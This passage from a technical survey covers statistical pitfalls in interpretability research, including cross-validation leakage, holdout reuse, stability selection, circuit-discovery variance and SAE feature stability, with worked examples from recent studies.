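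With $K_o$ outer folds, $K_i$ inner folds and $|\mathcal S|$ candidates, nested cross-validation takes $K_o(K_i|\mathcal S|+1)$ fits. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial on such designs, gives this count. For 32 layers and five probe settings, with five outer and five inner folds, the total is 4,005 fits, which is manageable because the activations need to be computed only once. Refitting steering vectors in every fold would require thousands of new runs of the language model. But if the vectors come from separate data, the researcher can run every candidate once on every prompt, save the results, and do all the cross-fitting by averaging the saved numbers.

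Every step that uses the labels has to happen inside the cross-validation loop. If a researcher has 60 examples with random labels and 10,000 useless features, the best feature will have a correlation of about 0.5 with the labels by chance. If the researcher selects features using all 60 examples before dividing them into folds, that chance correlation will also appear in the test folds. *RobustModelMaker*, a software package by Barnard (2026), therefore repeats scaling, feature selection and tuning within each outer training set.

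### What the averaged score measures

The selected site can differ between folds, so the final score is an average over the sites the procedure picks. Di Cicco (2026) gives an example in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*. Qwen3-4B-Instruct attempted 444 programming tasks once each and passed the tests on 40% of them. Di Cicco trained probes to predict success from activations at the last prompt token, before the model had written any code. The search covered the last eight of the model's 36 layers and five strengths of regularization, which penalizes large probe weights.

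In each of 50 rounds, Di Cicco set aside a random 20% of the tasks, used five-fold cross-validation on the rest to choose a layer and a penalty, and tested the retrained probe on the tasks set aside. The average AUROC was 0.881. Layer 30 was chosen in 16 rounds, layer 29 in 13, layer 33 in eight, and one of the other five layers in the remaining 13. When Di Cicco evaluated the layers separately, each layer's average cross-validated AUROC was between 0.873 and 0.878.

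The 0.881 is therefore the expected result of searching these eight layers and keeping the best one, which in most rounds was not layer 30. The difference between the procedure's score and a single layer's effect is small here because the layers are almost equally good. But if a procedure picked a site with an effect of 0.9 in half the rounds and a site with an effect of 0.5 in the other half, its score would be 0.7, which is not the effect of either site. Estimating one site's effect requires fixing that site and measuring it on new data.

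The search range may also have been too narrow. Layer 29 won 13 times and was the earliest layer included, so earlier layers might do as well or better.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that for ordinary linear regression, even without a search, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other samples from the same population rather than the error of the model at hand. They also show that the usual confidence intervals can be much too narrow, because each example is used for both training and testing, which makes the scores from different folds correlated.

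Di Cicco reports a 95% interval of ±0.008 over the 50 rounds. All the rounds reuse the same 444 tasks, so the interval mainly reflects how the random splits vary. A standard formula for an AUROC of 0.88 with 178 successes and 266 failures gives a margin of about 0.035. The main conclusion still holds with this wider margin. A classifier using only prompt length had an AUROC of 0.657, and the probe still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations.

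### Related examples on both sides of a split

A random split does not make the evaluation data independent if the examples come in related groups. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trained probes to recognize categories of words from a model's vocabulary, which often contains several versions of a word that differ only in capitalization or a leading space. With a random split, 37% of the positive test items had another version in the training data. Keeping all versions of a word on the same side of the split lowered the median accuracy for Pythia-160M from 0.874 to 0.841. For one category, accuracy fell to 0.5, no better than guessing, so that category's earlier accuracy came entirely from the overlap.

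The effect can be much larger and can change which method looks best. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested detectors of false answers on questions about scientists. A random split puts different questions about the same person on both sides. The table compares the AUROC of two detectors under random splits and under splits that keep all questions about a person on one side.

| Model | Small neural network, random | Small neural network, by person | Exact perturbation, random | Exact perturbation, by person |
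|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.904 | 0.765 | 0.917 | 0.908 |
| Mistral | 0.867 | 0.681 | 0.846 | 0.824 |
| Qwen | 0.863 | 0.713 | 0.887 | 0.861 |

On Mistral, the neural network looks better with a random split and much worse when the people in the test set don't appear in the training data. A search over layers could go wrong in the same way, by favoring layers that identify people over layers that signal errors.

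Leakage can also push a score below chance. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. With a random split, many test examples had their partner in the training data, and the probe tended to assign them the partner's label. Accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, compared with 0.56 when both members of each pair were on the same side of the split. The paper concludes that accuracy on a leaky split cannot be used to choose a layer.

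*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) shows that splitting pairs between training and test data can make a probe's accuracy look too high or too low. An earlier version of the work trained one probe to predict which of two replies people preferred, using the difference $\Delta$ between their activations. Each pair also supplied a second row, $-\Delta$, with the opposite label. The probe's formula guaranteed that it would classify $-\Delta$ correctly if it classified $\Delta$ correctly, so a test row was not a real test if its mirror image was in the training data. That probe's accuracy was 84.5%. A second probe took one reply at a time as input, and 74% of its test replies had their partner in the training data. Its accuracy was 21.75%, and rose above chance when the split kept pairs together. The paper recommends counting the pairs that cross the split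 and confirming that there are none.

Prompts made from templates also need to be held out in groups. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) generated sentences by inserting words such as "man" and "woman" into 340 contexts. It kept each context within one fold and each pair of sentences together. It also included paraphrases to test whether the results depended on the templates' regular wording.

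Splitting by group removes the leakage but does not make the evaluation examples independent. Suppose 400 evaluation prompts come from 40 templates with 10 prompts each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the average is then $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$ times as large as for independent prompts, so the 400 prompts give the same precision as about 108 independent ones. For a success rate of 0.80, the 95% margin of error grows from 0.039 to 0.075. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) collected several answers to each question and computed its confidence intervals by resampling whole questions instead of single answers.

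The right grouping depends on what will be new when someone uses the site. If future prompts will come from new templates, the split should hold out whole templates. Baygin and colleagues warn that repeating a split many times cannot fix the wrong grouping, because the scores may be very stable and still measure performance on an easier problem.

### Consulting the evaluation set repeatedly

An evaluation set also loses its independence if the researcher uses it repeatedly. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains the problem by counting the possible answers. Suppose a researcher asks whether a site passes a test on the evaluation data, adjusts the search, and asks again. After $k$ yes-or-no answers, there are $2^k$ possible sequences of answers, and each might have led to a different site. A valid interval has to allow for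 all $2^k$ possible sites, although the researcher tested only $k$.

With 400 evaluation prompts, Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any score between 0 and 1, gives a 95% margin of error of 0.068 for a site fixed in advance. If the choice of site depends on yes-or-no answers computed from those prompts, the margin grows to 0.115 after ten answers and 0.148 after 20. An exact score gives more information than a yes-or-no answer, since a success rate on 400 prompts can take 401 values.

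Researchers learn less about the held-out data from answers they already expected. If a researcher asks up to 20 questions but stops at the second "no", only 211 sequences of answers are possible instead of about a million, and the margin is 0.106. Dwork and colleagues' SparseValidate is based on this idea.

Their better-known method, Thresholdout, is often called the reusable holdout. The researcher can study a training set freely but can query the holdout set only through a program. Each query gives every example a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 if steering at layer 14 changed the answer and 0 if it didn't. The program compares the average scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, it returns the training average, so the researcher learns only that the two roughly agree. Otherwise it returns the holdout average with noise added and subtracts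 one from a budget $B$. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The noise limits how much any answer can reveal about individual holdout examples, which prevents the researcher from gradually fitting the search to them. With probability at least $1-\beta$, all answers to $m$ queries are within $\tau$ of the true averages until the budget runs out, if the holdout size $n$ is at least of the order

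$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\,\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\!\big(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau\big)}\right\}.$$

The number of queries appears only inside logarithms, so the researcher can ask very many as long as few of them expose overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this limit as a weakness, since the number of overfitting-exposing queries the holdout can handle grows only with the square of its size.

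For 100 queries, a tolerance of 0.1, a 5% chance of error and a budget of one, the full theorem's guarantee requires about 1.4 million holdout examples. If the researcher fixes all 100 queries in advance, Hoeffding's inequality with a Bonferroni correction requires only 415. The theorem gives only a sufficient size, so smaller sets may work in practice, but it guarantees nothing for an interpretability study with a few hundred prompts. Such a study is better off keeping a fresh set for one final measurement.

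### Freezing the choice before measuring

In some recent studies, researchers commit to every choice in writing before they open the evaluation data. Erramilli (2026) did this in *ObserverBench* when searching for attention heads that help Qwen2.5-7B copy. Each prompt lists three pairs, such as "A red, B blue, C green", and later repeats one of the letters. The model should then prefer the matching color to the other two.

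Erramilli assigned 3,072 prompts to separate sets before scoring any of them, and kept only those on which the model already preferred the right answer by a clear margin. The search had four steps:

1. Rank all 784 heads by how much they attend to the right answer.
2. Replace the output of each of the top 32 with its average value, one head at a time, on a separate set of prompts.
3. Keep eight heads, at most two per layer, using the lower end of each effect's confidence interval. This favors heads whose effects are reliably large over those with one lucky high estimate.
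4. Test the eight together on 256 new prompts against eight control heads from the same layers, matched on attention and output size but not on their effects.

Removing the chosen heads lowered the right answer's logit relative to the wrong answers by 3.454 on average, which cut its relative probability by a factor of about 32. Removing the controls lowered the relative logit by 0.170. The difference was 3.284, with a 95% interval from 3.053 to 3.520 that accounts for related prompts. Setting the heads to zero instead gave a similar difference of 3.552. This is strong evidence that these eight heads, as a group, contribute to the right answer on prompts the model can already solve. Before filtering, the right answer was the model's top next-token prediction on only 24% of prompts.

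Erramilli then held out interventions as well as prompts. The study used 128 of the 256 possible subsets of the eight heads to fit models that predict the effect of removing a subset, and tested the models on the other 128 with new prompts. Adding up the heads' separate effects gave an average error of 0.121 logits, while a model that also included interactions between pairs of heads had an average error of 0.040. Private records show the order in which Erramilli opened the data, but the plan was not registered outside the study.

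Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, froze a steering method before testing it. Their models had to decide whether to call a tool, ask for missing information, answer directly or decline. The steering targeted cases where a model called a tool when it should have declined. Li and Li divided 3,652 questions into 2,556 for training, 548 for validation and 548 for testing. They computed the steering vector from training data, used training and validation data to build a classifier that decides when to steer, and set the steering strength on development data.

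They chose the layer in each new model by relative depth instead of searching for the best one. They had steered an earlier 28-layer model at layer 16, and the same proportion gave layer 21 of 36 in Qwen3-8B. This may miss a better layer, but it adds no candidates to the search. They ran each final evaluation once, along with 59 random vectors of the same size.

The main score is the number of errors that changed to the right action minus the number that changed to another wrong action, with the difference divided by the total number of errors of the targeted type.

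| Model | Targeted errors | Moved to the right action | Moved to another wrong action | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87 | 38 | 14 | 0.276 (0.115 to 0.425) |
| Qwen3-4B | 124 | 37 | 27 | 0.081 (−0.048 to 0.202) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96 | 17 | 10 | 0.073 (−0.031 to 0.177) |

No random vector matched the real one in any model, which gives the lowest possible p-value, 1/60. But Li and Li had decided in advance to also require the whole interval to be above zero, so they accepted the result for Qwen3-8B but not for the other two models. Overall accuracy would not have separated the two Qwen models, because steering corrected a net 40 decisions in one and 39 in the other, and changes from one wrong action to another do not affect accuracy.

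The declined results may reflect small samples. Of the errors that changed in Qwen3-4B, 58% moved to the right action. Li and Li estimate that they would need 245 changed errors to show that such a rate is above 50%, and they had 64. They dropped Qwen3.5-9B before steering because it had 29 correct reference examples and the rules required 30. It would have qualified in 57% of other random splits, so even under a fixed rule, whether a model qualifies can depend on the split. Li and Li also disclose three procedural changes and a restart, all recorded before they saw the final results.

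Even the accepted result provides little evidence on whether steering harms correct decisions. The classifier triggered steering on only six decisions that Qwen3-8B had already made correctly. None of them changed, but with so few cases the true rate of harm could be as high as 39%.

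## What does it show if the same site is chosen again and again?

Measuring a site on fresh data shows how well that site works, but not whether the search would pick it again from different prompts. To find out, a researcher can rerun the search on random subsets of the data and count how often each candidate is chosen. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) turned this idea into a general method for choosing variables in statistical models.

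### Stability selection and its error bound

Suppose a researcher is looking for attention heads that matter for some behavior. They run the whole search on a random half of the prompts and note which heads it selects. They repeat this many times, drawing a new half each time, and keep every head selected in at least a fraction $\tau$ of the runs. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed setting $\tau$ between 0.6 and 0.9. They also proposed 100 repetitions, which seems to be enough in most cases according to *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014).

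Meinshausen and Bühlmann also proved an upper limit on the expected number of useless variables that pass. The proof assumes that the search does better than random guessing and that the useless variables are exchangeable, so that none is more likely to be picked than another. The second assumption is probably false for attention heads, because a head with unusually large outputs, for example, could score high by chance more often than others.

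*Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) introduced a version whose bounds need neither assumption, as *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) notes. The researcher randomly splits the prompts into two halves, called a complementary pair, runs the search on each half, and repeats this with new splits.

Let $p$ be the number of candidates and $q$ the average number that the search keeps on each half. A search that kept $q$ candidates blindly would pick each one with probability $q/p$. Call a candidate rarely selected if the real search picks it from a half-size sample with at most that probability. The expected number of rarely selected candidates that reach the threshold is then at most

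$$\frac{q^2}{(2\tau-1)\,p}, \qquad \tau > \tfrac12.$$

For 1,024 heads, 20 picks per half and a threshold of 0.9, the bound is $400/(0.8 \times 1024)$, so on average at most about 0.5 heads with a selection probability below 2% pass the threshold. If the search keeps 100 heads per half, the bound rises to about 12. For a sweep that keeps only the best of 32 layers, it is about 0.04.

To prove the bound, let $\pi_k$ be the probability that the search picks head $k$ from a half-size sample. The two halves of a pair contain different prompts, so the search picks the head on both with probability $\pi_k^2$. A head with a selection frequency of at least $\tau$ must have been picked on both halves in at least a share $2\tau-1$ of the pairs. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most $\pi_k^2/(2\tau-1)$. For rarely selected heads, $\pi_k^2$ is at most $(q/p)\,\pi_k$, and the $\pi_k$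 add up to at most $q$, which gives the bound. The bound holds even for a single pair, though more pairs make the frequencies less noisy.

*2D Stability Selection* (2026) gives the conditions for a bound of this kind. The examples must be independent, and the search on each half may use only that half. The researcher must fix the search settings beforehand or tune them on the same half. Prompts written from one template therefore belong in the same half.

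The bound applies to heads with a low chance of selection, which may differ from heads with no causal effect. If the score measures attention to the right answer, a head that attends to it without influencing the output may be selected every time, so the bound would not cover it. A head with a real but weak effect may rarely be selected, and its exclusion then counts as a success under the bound. *2D Stability Selection* extends the result to any fixed set of candidates, including the heads with no causal effect, but the bound would then depend on how often the search selects those heads, which nobody knows.

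### Why the frequencies can mislead

All the half-samples come from the same collection of prompts, so if layer 14 did well by luck on the full collection, it will also do well on most halves. Suppose two layers are equally good and their errors are independent and normal. Each has a 50% chance of scoring higher on new data, but the layer that scored higher on the full data will also score higher on an average of 75% of the random halves. In one dataset out of five, it will score higher on at least 90% of them.

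This does not contradict the bound. With two candidates and one pick, the bound allows up to 0.625 rarely selected candidates through on average, and the true average is 0.2. The selection frequency of a layer named in advance is also unbiased. The bias appears when a researcher looks up the frequency of whichever layer won, and the winner's score is biased in much the same way.

Some researchers use bootstrap samples instead of halves. For each sample, they draw as many prompts as the original dataset contains, with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. Bootstrap samples inflate the winner's frequency in the same way halves do. Also, if the search includes cross-validation, copies of one prompt can end up in both the training and the test fold, which favors layers where a probe can memorize.

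Harris and Breheny (2025), in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*, found a related bias in penalized regression, a family of methods that pull estimated coefficients toward zero. Bootstrapping added "extra bias" to the estimates, and the bootstrap intervals contained the true coefficients less often than they should. With 200 observations, the problem grew as the number of variables rose from 20 to 200. The result concerns intervals, but bias in the estimates can also distort selection frequencies, because the lasso, one of the methods they studied, selects a variable whenever its estimate is not exactly zero.

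### Split votes

A site can also have a low selection frequency because other sites work about as well. Suppose layers 13, 14 and 15 work equally well and better than all the others. Each is chosen in about a third of the half-samples, so none reaches even a threshold of 0.6, although one of the three is chosen almost every time. The same can happen when an effect is spread over many heads. If 40 heads contribute equally and the search keeps 20, each has a selection frequency of around 50%.

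*Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (Zhang, Bien and Taeb, 2025) illustrates this "vote splitting" with two genes associated with the course of breast cancer. Their activity levels have a correlation of 0.974. About half the subsamples may select one gene and half the other, so both can look unstable.

One remedy is to count votes for groups. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) describes a method in which a group gets a vote whenever the search picks any of its members. A researcher could divide 32 layers into eight blocks of four and see which block gets the most votes. The researcher has to fix the groups before counting the votes, since otherwise they could draw a boundary around whichever layers happened to win.

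Zhang, Bien and Taeb's own remedy needs no groups. It gives a feature partial credit when a subsample selects other features that carry the same information. Let $x_j$ be the vector of feature $j$'s values on all the examples, and let $P_b$ be the projection onto the space spanned by the features selected in subsample $b$. The stability of feature $j$ over $B$ subsamples is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\lVert P_b\,x_j\rVert^2}{\lVert x_j\rVert^2}.$$

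A subsample contributes 1 to a feature's stability if it selects that feature, and 0.949, the squared correlation, if it selects only the other gene in the example. If half the subsamples select one gene and half select the other, each gene has a stability of 0.97 instead of 0.50.

On simulated data with a threshold of 0.8, ordinary stability selection kept no features and had a test error of 17.38. The version with groups kept 8 features, with an error of 9.20, and the subspace version kept 12, with an error of 0.32. The subspace version also returns several alternative sets, because two features that can replace each other do not both belong in one model.

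Grouping SAE features that are active on the same prompts suits probes better than interventions. Two such features give a probe the same information, but adding their directions to the residual stream may have different effects, so a researcher who groups them should test interventions on both.

### How much circuits vary

Most evidence on repeated searches in language models concerns circuits. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that is said to carry out a task. Each connection, called an edge, means that one component reads what another has written to the residual stream. Studies usually compare two circuits by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. Two circuits of equal size that share 72% of their edges have an overlap of 0.56.

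Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated circuit searches on 100 bootstrap samples, on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. They searched GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B for circuits that pick the right name in a sentence, choose a singular or plural verb, or complete a range of years with a later year. Their search method, EAP-IG, uses gradients to approximate the effect of patching each edge, averages that effect over a dataset and keeps the edges with the largest effects. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model.

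| Data for each search | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8. The average here is far below 0.8.

They take the higher overlap on new and paraphrased data as a sign that the general mechanism is fairly robust. But sampling noise should be as large between new datasets as between bootstrap samples of the same size, so it cannot explain that gap. The rows are also hard to compare because the paraphrase row leaves out the verb task, on which circuits in one of the Llama models had errors of 0.73 to 0.76.

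Some of the variation comes from the model itself, because an edge's effect differs from input to input. On GPT-2 small, when edge effects were measured by exact patching, their standard deviation across inputs was often about half their average. With the gradient approximation, it often exceeded the average. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but an edge near the cutoff can still be included in the circuit one time and left out the next.

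Changing the search settings had even larger effects. For the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one setting gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three edges (an overlap of 0.086), yet their errors were similar, at 0.19 and 0.20.

By contrast, *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes circuits from the same family of methods as "highly stable" across resamples. The toolkit scores whole components or single neurons instead of edges. This may explain part of the disagreement, since two circuits can contain the same heads but connect them differently.

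### Where the variation comes from

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced some of the instability to the way EAP-IG scores edges. EAP-IG moves the input in equal steps from a corrupted prompt to a clean one and gives the gradient at every step the same weight. But an activation may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by the actual change:

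$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a^K-a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a^k}, \qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a^k}\,(a^{k+1}-a^k).$$

Here $M$ is the output being explained, $a^k$ is the activation after $k$ steps, and $K$ is the number of steps. Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. Across four models and three tasks, the circuits found with CEAP overlapped with each other about as much as those found with EAP-IG, or more. Better scoring can therefore remove some of the instability.

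Better scoring did not remove the variation caused by prompt templates. Wu and colleagues searched for a circuit separately on each of 1,000 prompts for the verb task in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and the circuits overlapped heavily within each group but almost not at all between them. An average over all the prompts therefore mixes different circuits. Random half-samples would not reveal this, because each half contains roughly the same mix of templates.

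A circuit's measured quality also varies from prompt to prompt, but Wu and colleagues consider this mostly harmless. Their measure divides the gap between circuit and model by the size of the model's own response, so a small response can make a small gap look large. If the model's response is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the gap is only 0.20 but the score is 20.

### Different circuits, same behavior

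Searches that find circuits with low overlap may still have found the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a copying task. The model reads five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and should continue with the target. Four conditions each used words from a different frequency band, and a control condition mixed all four bands. The researchers ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, with new prompts for each search, which gave 75 circuits.

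The searches used ACDC, which tests edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the model's output. The table shows how much the circuits overlap and how accurately each one performs the task when the edges outside it carry activations from corrupted prompts.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
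|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Larger models usually had less stable circuits. In the 1.4B model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three searches for the same condition, compared with 68% to 73% in the smallest model. But the circuits worked about as well on one another's prompts as on their own. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on data from another search in the same condition, its accuracy averaged 0.990 to 1.017 times its accuracy on its own test data, depending on the model.

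Keeping only the edges shared by all five conditions would have discarded much of what makes these circuits work. In the 1.4B model, those edges alone had only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges shared by three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the gap to the full circuit in every model except the smallest. We would expect this if the model has several routes for the same information and each search keeps a different one.

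Equal accuracy does not prove that two circuits compute the answer in the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped residual-stream activations between prompts from different bands, and in all but the smallest model, the output followed the swapped activation at least 94% of the time. However, late in the network the activation may already contain the answer, so the swap is weak evidence of how the model found it.

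Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran a more convincing test, one with a known answer. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules and confirmed by ablation that, in six of the models, the rules relied on different components. The same analysis then detected the difference. One result fits a single mechanism less well. In the 1.4B model, circuits found on rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common ones, but circuits found on more common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. They attribute this gap to the larger size of the circuits for rare words.

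The search method matters too. When EAP-IG kept as many edges as ACDC, its circuits had an accuracy of 0.15 or less in the four larger models. Low overlap between circuits with low accuracy may reflect only noise, so a study of stability should report both overlap and accuracy.

### Certified Circuits

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) uses a method closely related to stability selection. It deletes each example from the dataset with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, runs any circuit search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component is "in" if the search picks it in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs, and "out" if the search omits it in more than that fraction. Otherwise the method abstains. The final circuit contains only the "in" components.

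The method also guarantees that a verdict survives up to $r$ changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example. With probability $p_{\text{del}}^r$, the random deletion removes every changed example, and the search then sees exactly what it would have seen before. The changes can therefore shift a component's selection probability by at most $1-p_{\text{del}}^r$. A probability above $\tau$ stays above one half as long as $p_{\text{del}}^r \ge 1.5-\tau$, which gives

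$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor.$$

For image models, Anani and colleagues used $p_{\text{del}}=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, so $r=1$. A deletion probability of 0.99 would give $r=59$, but each run would use only about 1% of the examples. Because the 1,000 runs only estimate the selection probability, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty.

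Anani and colleagues state that the verdict stays the same. The calculation supports the slightly weaker claim that a component cannot switch from included to excluded. Its selection probability could still fall from 96% to 60%, and the method would then abstain.

They tested the method on ResNet-101, an image classifier, using 100 ImageNet classes. For each class, they found a circuit, set all other channels to zero, and measured how often the network still recognized images of that class. They then tested the same circuits on four collections of unusual or degraded images.

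| Images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| OOD-CV | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The certified circuits were also smaller. On ImageNet, they kept 34% of the channels, compared with 70% for the ordinary circuits.

These accuracies are hard to interpret because each circuit was scored only on images of its own class. A crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 1. One circuit reaches 0.94 on images where the full network reaches 0.07, which suggests that restricting the network to a circuit at least favors that circuit's class. Measuring how often each circuit wrongly reports its class on other images would show whether it recognizes the class or merely favors it. The table also uses the circuit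 size with the highest accuracy on each collection, which somewhat inflates the results for both kinds of circuit.

In GPT-2 small, ordinary and certified circuits both reached 100% accuracy on three tasks with prompts like those used in the search, but the certified circuits had 38% to 75% fewer edges. On shifted prompts, the certified circuits were more accurate than the ordinary ones on a harder version of the name task (91% compared with 85%) and about equally accurate on the other two tasks. The guarantee does not explain any gains on shifted data, because it covers only a few edits to the dataset, not a switch to a different one.

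### Features that depend on the training seed

Repeated searches over SAE features usually use the same set of features. But SAE training starts from random numbers set by a seed, and a different seed gives a different set of features.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 8,192 features on one layer of Pythia-70M, using three seeds and the same data in the same order. They called a feature stable if the SAEs from both other seeds had a feature pointing in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. After training on a billion tokens, the share of stable features depended strongly on how many features could be active at once.

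| Active features per token | Stable features |
|---|---|
| 64 | 64.2% |
| 128 | 55.7% |
| 256 | 3.4% |

Many features in the last SAE were almost never active, but even among the others, only about 16% were stable. Lim and colleagues point out that the shared data order probably made features easier to match. They also cite an earlier finding that two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds shared only 30% of their features.

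The amount of training data also affects whether SAEs find the same features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained on 5 million and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Only 2% of features from the 5-million-token SAE had a close match in the reference, compared with 29% from the 50-million-token SAE. Yet the 50-million-token SAE reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the reference, so good reconstruction is not evidence that another run would find the same features.

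Researchers can sometimes find the stable features by training only one SAE. Lim and colleagues predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.87 from six statistics of a single SAE. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction lies to those of its ten nearest neighbors. Features in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones, contrary to what the researchers expected.

Unstable features may still describe something real. Ghosh and colleagues cite work showing that such features individually carry little information and cluster in low-dimensional subspaces that reappear across seeds. SAEs trained with different seeds may therefore divide the same subspace into different directions, in which case stability should be scored for the subspace rather than for each feature. Seed instability weakens the claim that a feature is a natural unit of the model's computation, but it doesn't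 invalidate a measured steering effect, because the researcher can save the vector and reuse it.

### Selection frequency and effect size

Selection frequency depends on a site's lead over its rivals, not on the size of its effect. For two candidates with true effects $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and independent normal errors with standard error $s$ on a half-sample, the search picks the first with probability

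$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta_1-\theta_2}{\sqrt2\,s}\right).$$

If steering at either of two layers raises the rate of a behavior from 0.2 to 0.9, each layer is chosen only half the time, even though both have a large effect. A probe with an AUROC of only 0.52 would be chosen over 31 useless ones almost every time if the half-samples were large enough. Adding data moves the best site's selection frequency closer to 1, however small its lead, but doesn't change its effect.

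Averaging the winning scores over many half-samples also overestimates the effect, because selection inflates the winner's score more when there is less data. For 32 equally good layers with a standard error of 0.03 on the full data, the average overestimate grows from 0.062 to 0.088 when the data is halved. It is better to measure each half's winner on the other half, which is easy when the half-samples come in complementary pairs. But this is a form of cross-fitting, so the average describes the search procedure. Estimating the effect of a particular site still requires new prompts.

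## Does the score used for choosing measure what the intervention does?

Corrections and held-out data can give an unbiased estimate of only the quantity the researcher scored. Suppose a researcher ranks 32 layers by probe AUROC and plans to steer at the top-ranked one. A perfect correction would give that layer's true AUROC, but it wouldn't show whether steering there changes the model's behavior.

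Some scores, such as probe accuracy, correlation with a label and the separation between two classes, are computed from activations recorded while the network runs normally. Knockoff selection of SAE features also uses these activations. It limits the share of selected features that have no association with the label, rather than the share that have no effect on the output. Other scores measure how the output responds to an edit, such as ablation, patching or steering. A gradient does this for a very small edit.

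Where a feature is active can be a poor guide to what adding it does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen identified the feature that was most active where a model called itself an AI. When they added that feature at high strength, the model stopped calling itself an AI.

### What natural activations leave open

Suppose a layer's activations have three coordinates, and the third is zero on every natural prompt. One network's output is $x_1$, and another's is $x_1 + 5x_3$. The two networks agree on all natural prompts, so any score computed from natural activations and outputs is the same for both. Adding 1 to the third coordinate leaves the first network's output unchanged but raises the second's by 5. The 5 could be any other number, positive or negative, so the natural data don't determine the size or sign of the effect.

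Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version. Let $V$ be the space spanned by the differences between natural activations, let $x_0$ be one of those activations, and let $\zeta$ be a vector perpendicular to $V$. The network outputs

$$F(x) \quad\text{and}\quad F(x) + \zeta^\top(x - x_0)$$

are equal on all natural activations. But the average effect of an edit differs between them by $\zeta^\top \bar u$, where $\bar u$ is the average edit. If any part of $\bar u$ lies outside $V$, some choice of $\zeta$ makes this difference any number at all. Neither a larger sample from the same distribution nor a correction for selection removes the ambiguity.

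In Guo and colleagues' data, a median of more than 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside the observed span. This is partly because the samples were small. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups with the same task, answer and length, and no group had more than 11 prompts, which can span at most ten of the hundreds or thousands of dimensions. More prompts would widen the span. A researcher with access to the network can also avoid the problem by computing gradients, which depend on how the network responds as well as on the activations it has produced.

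### Probes and gradients compared

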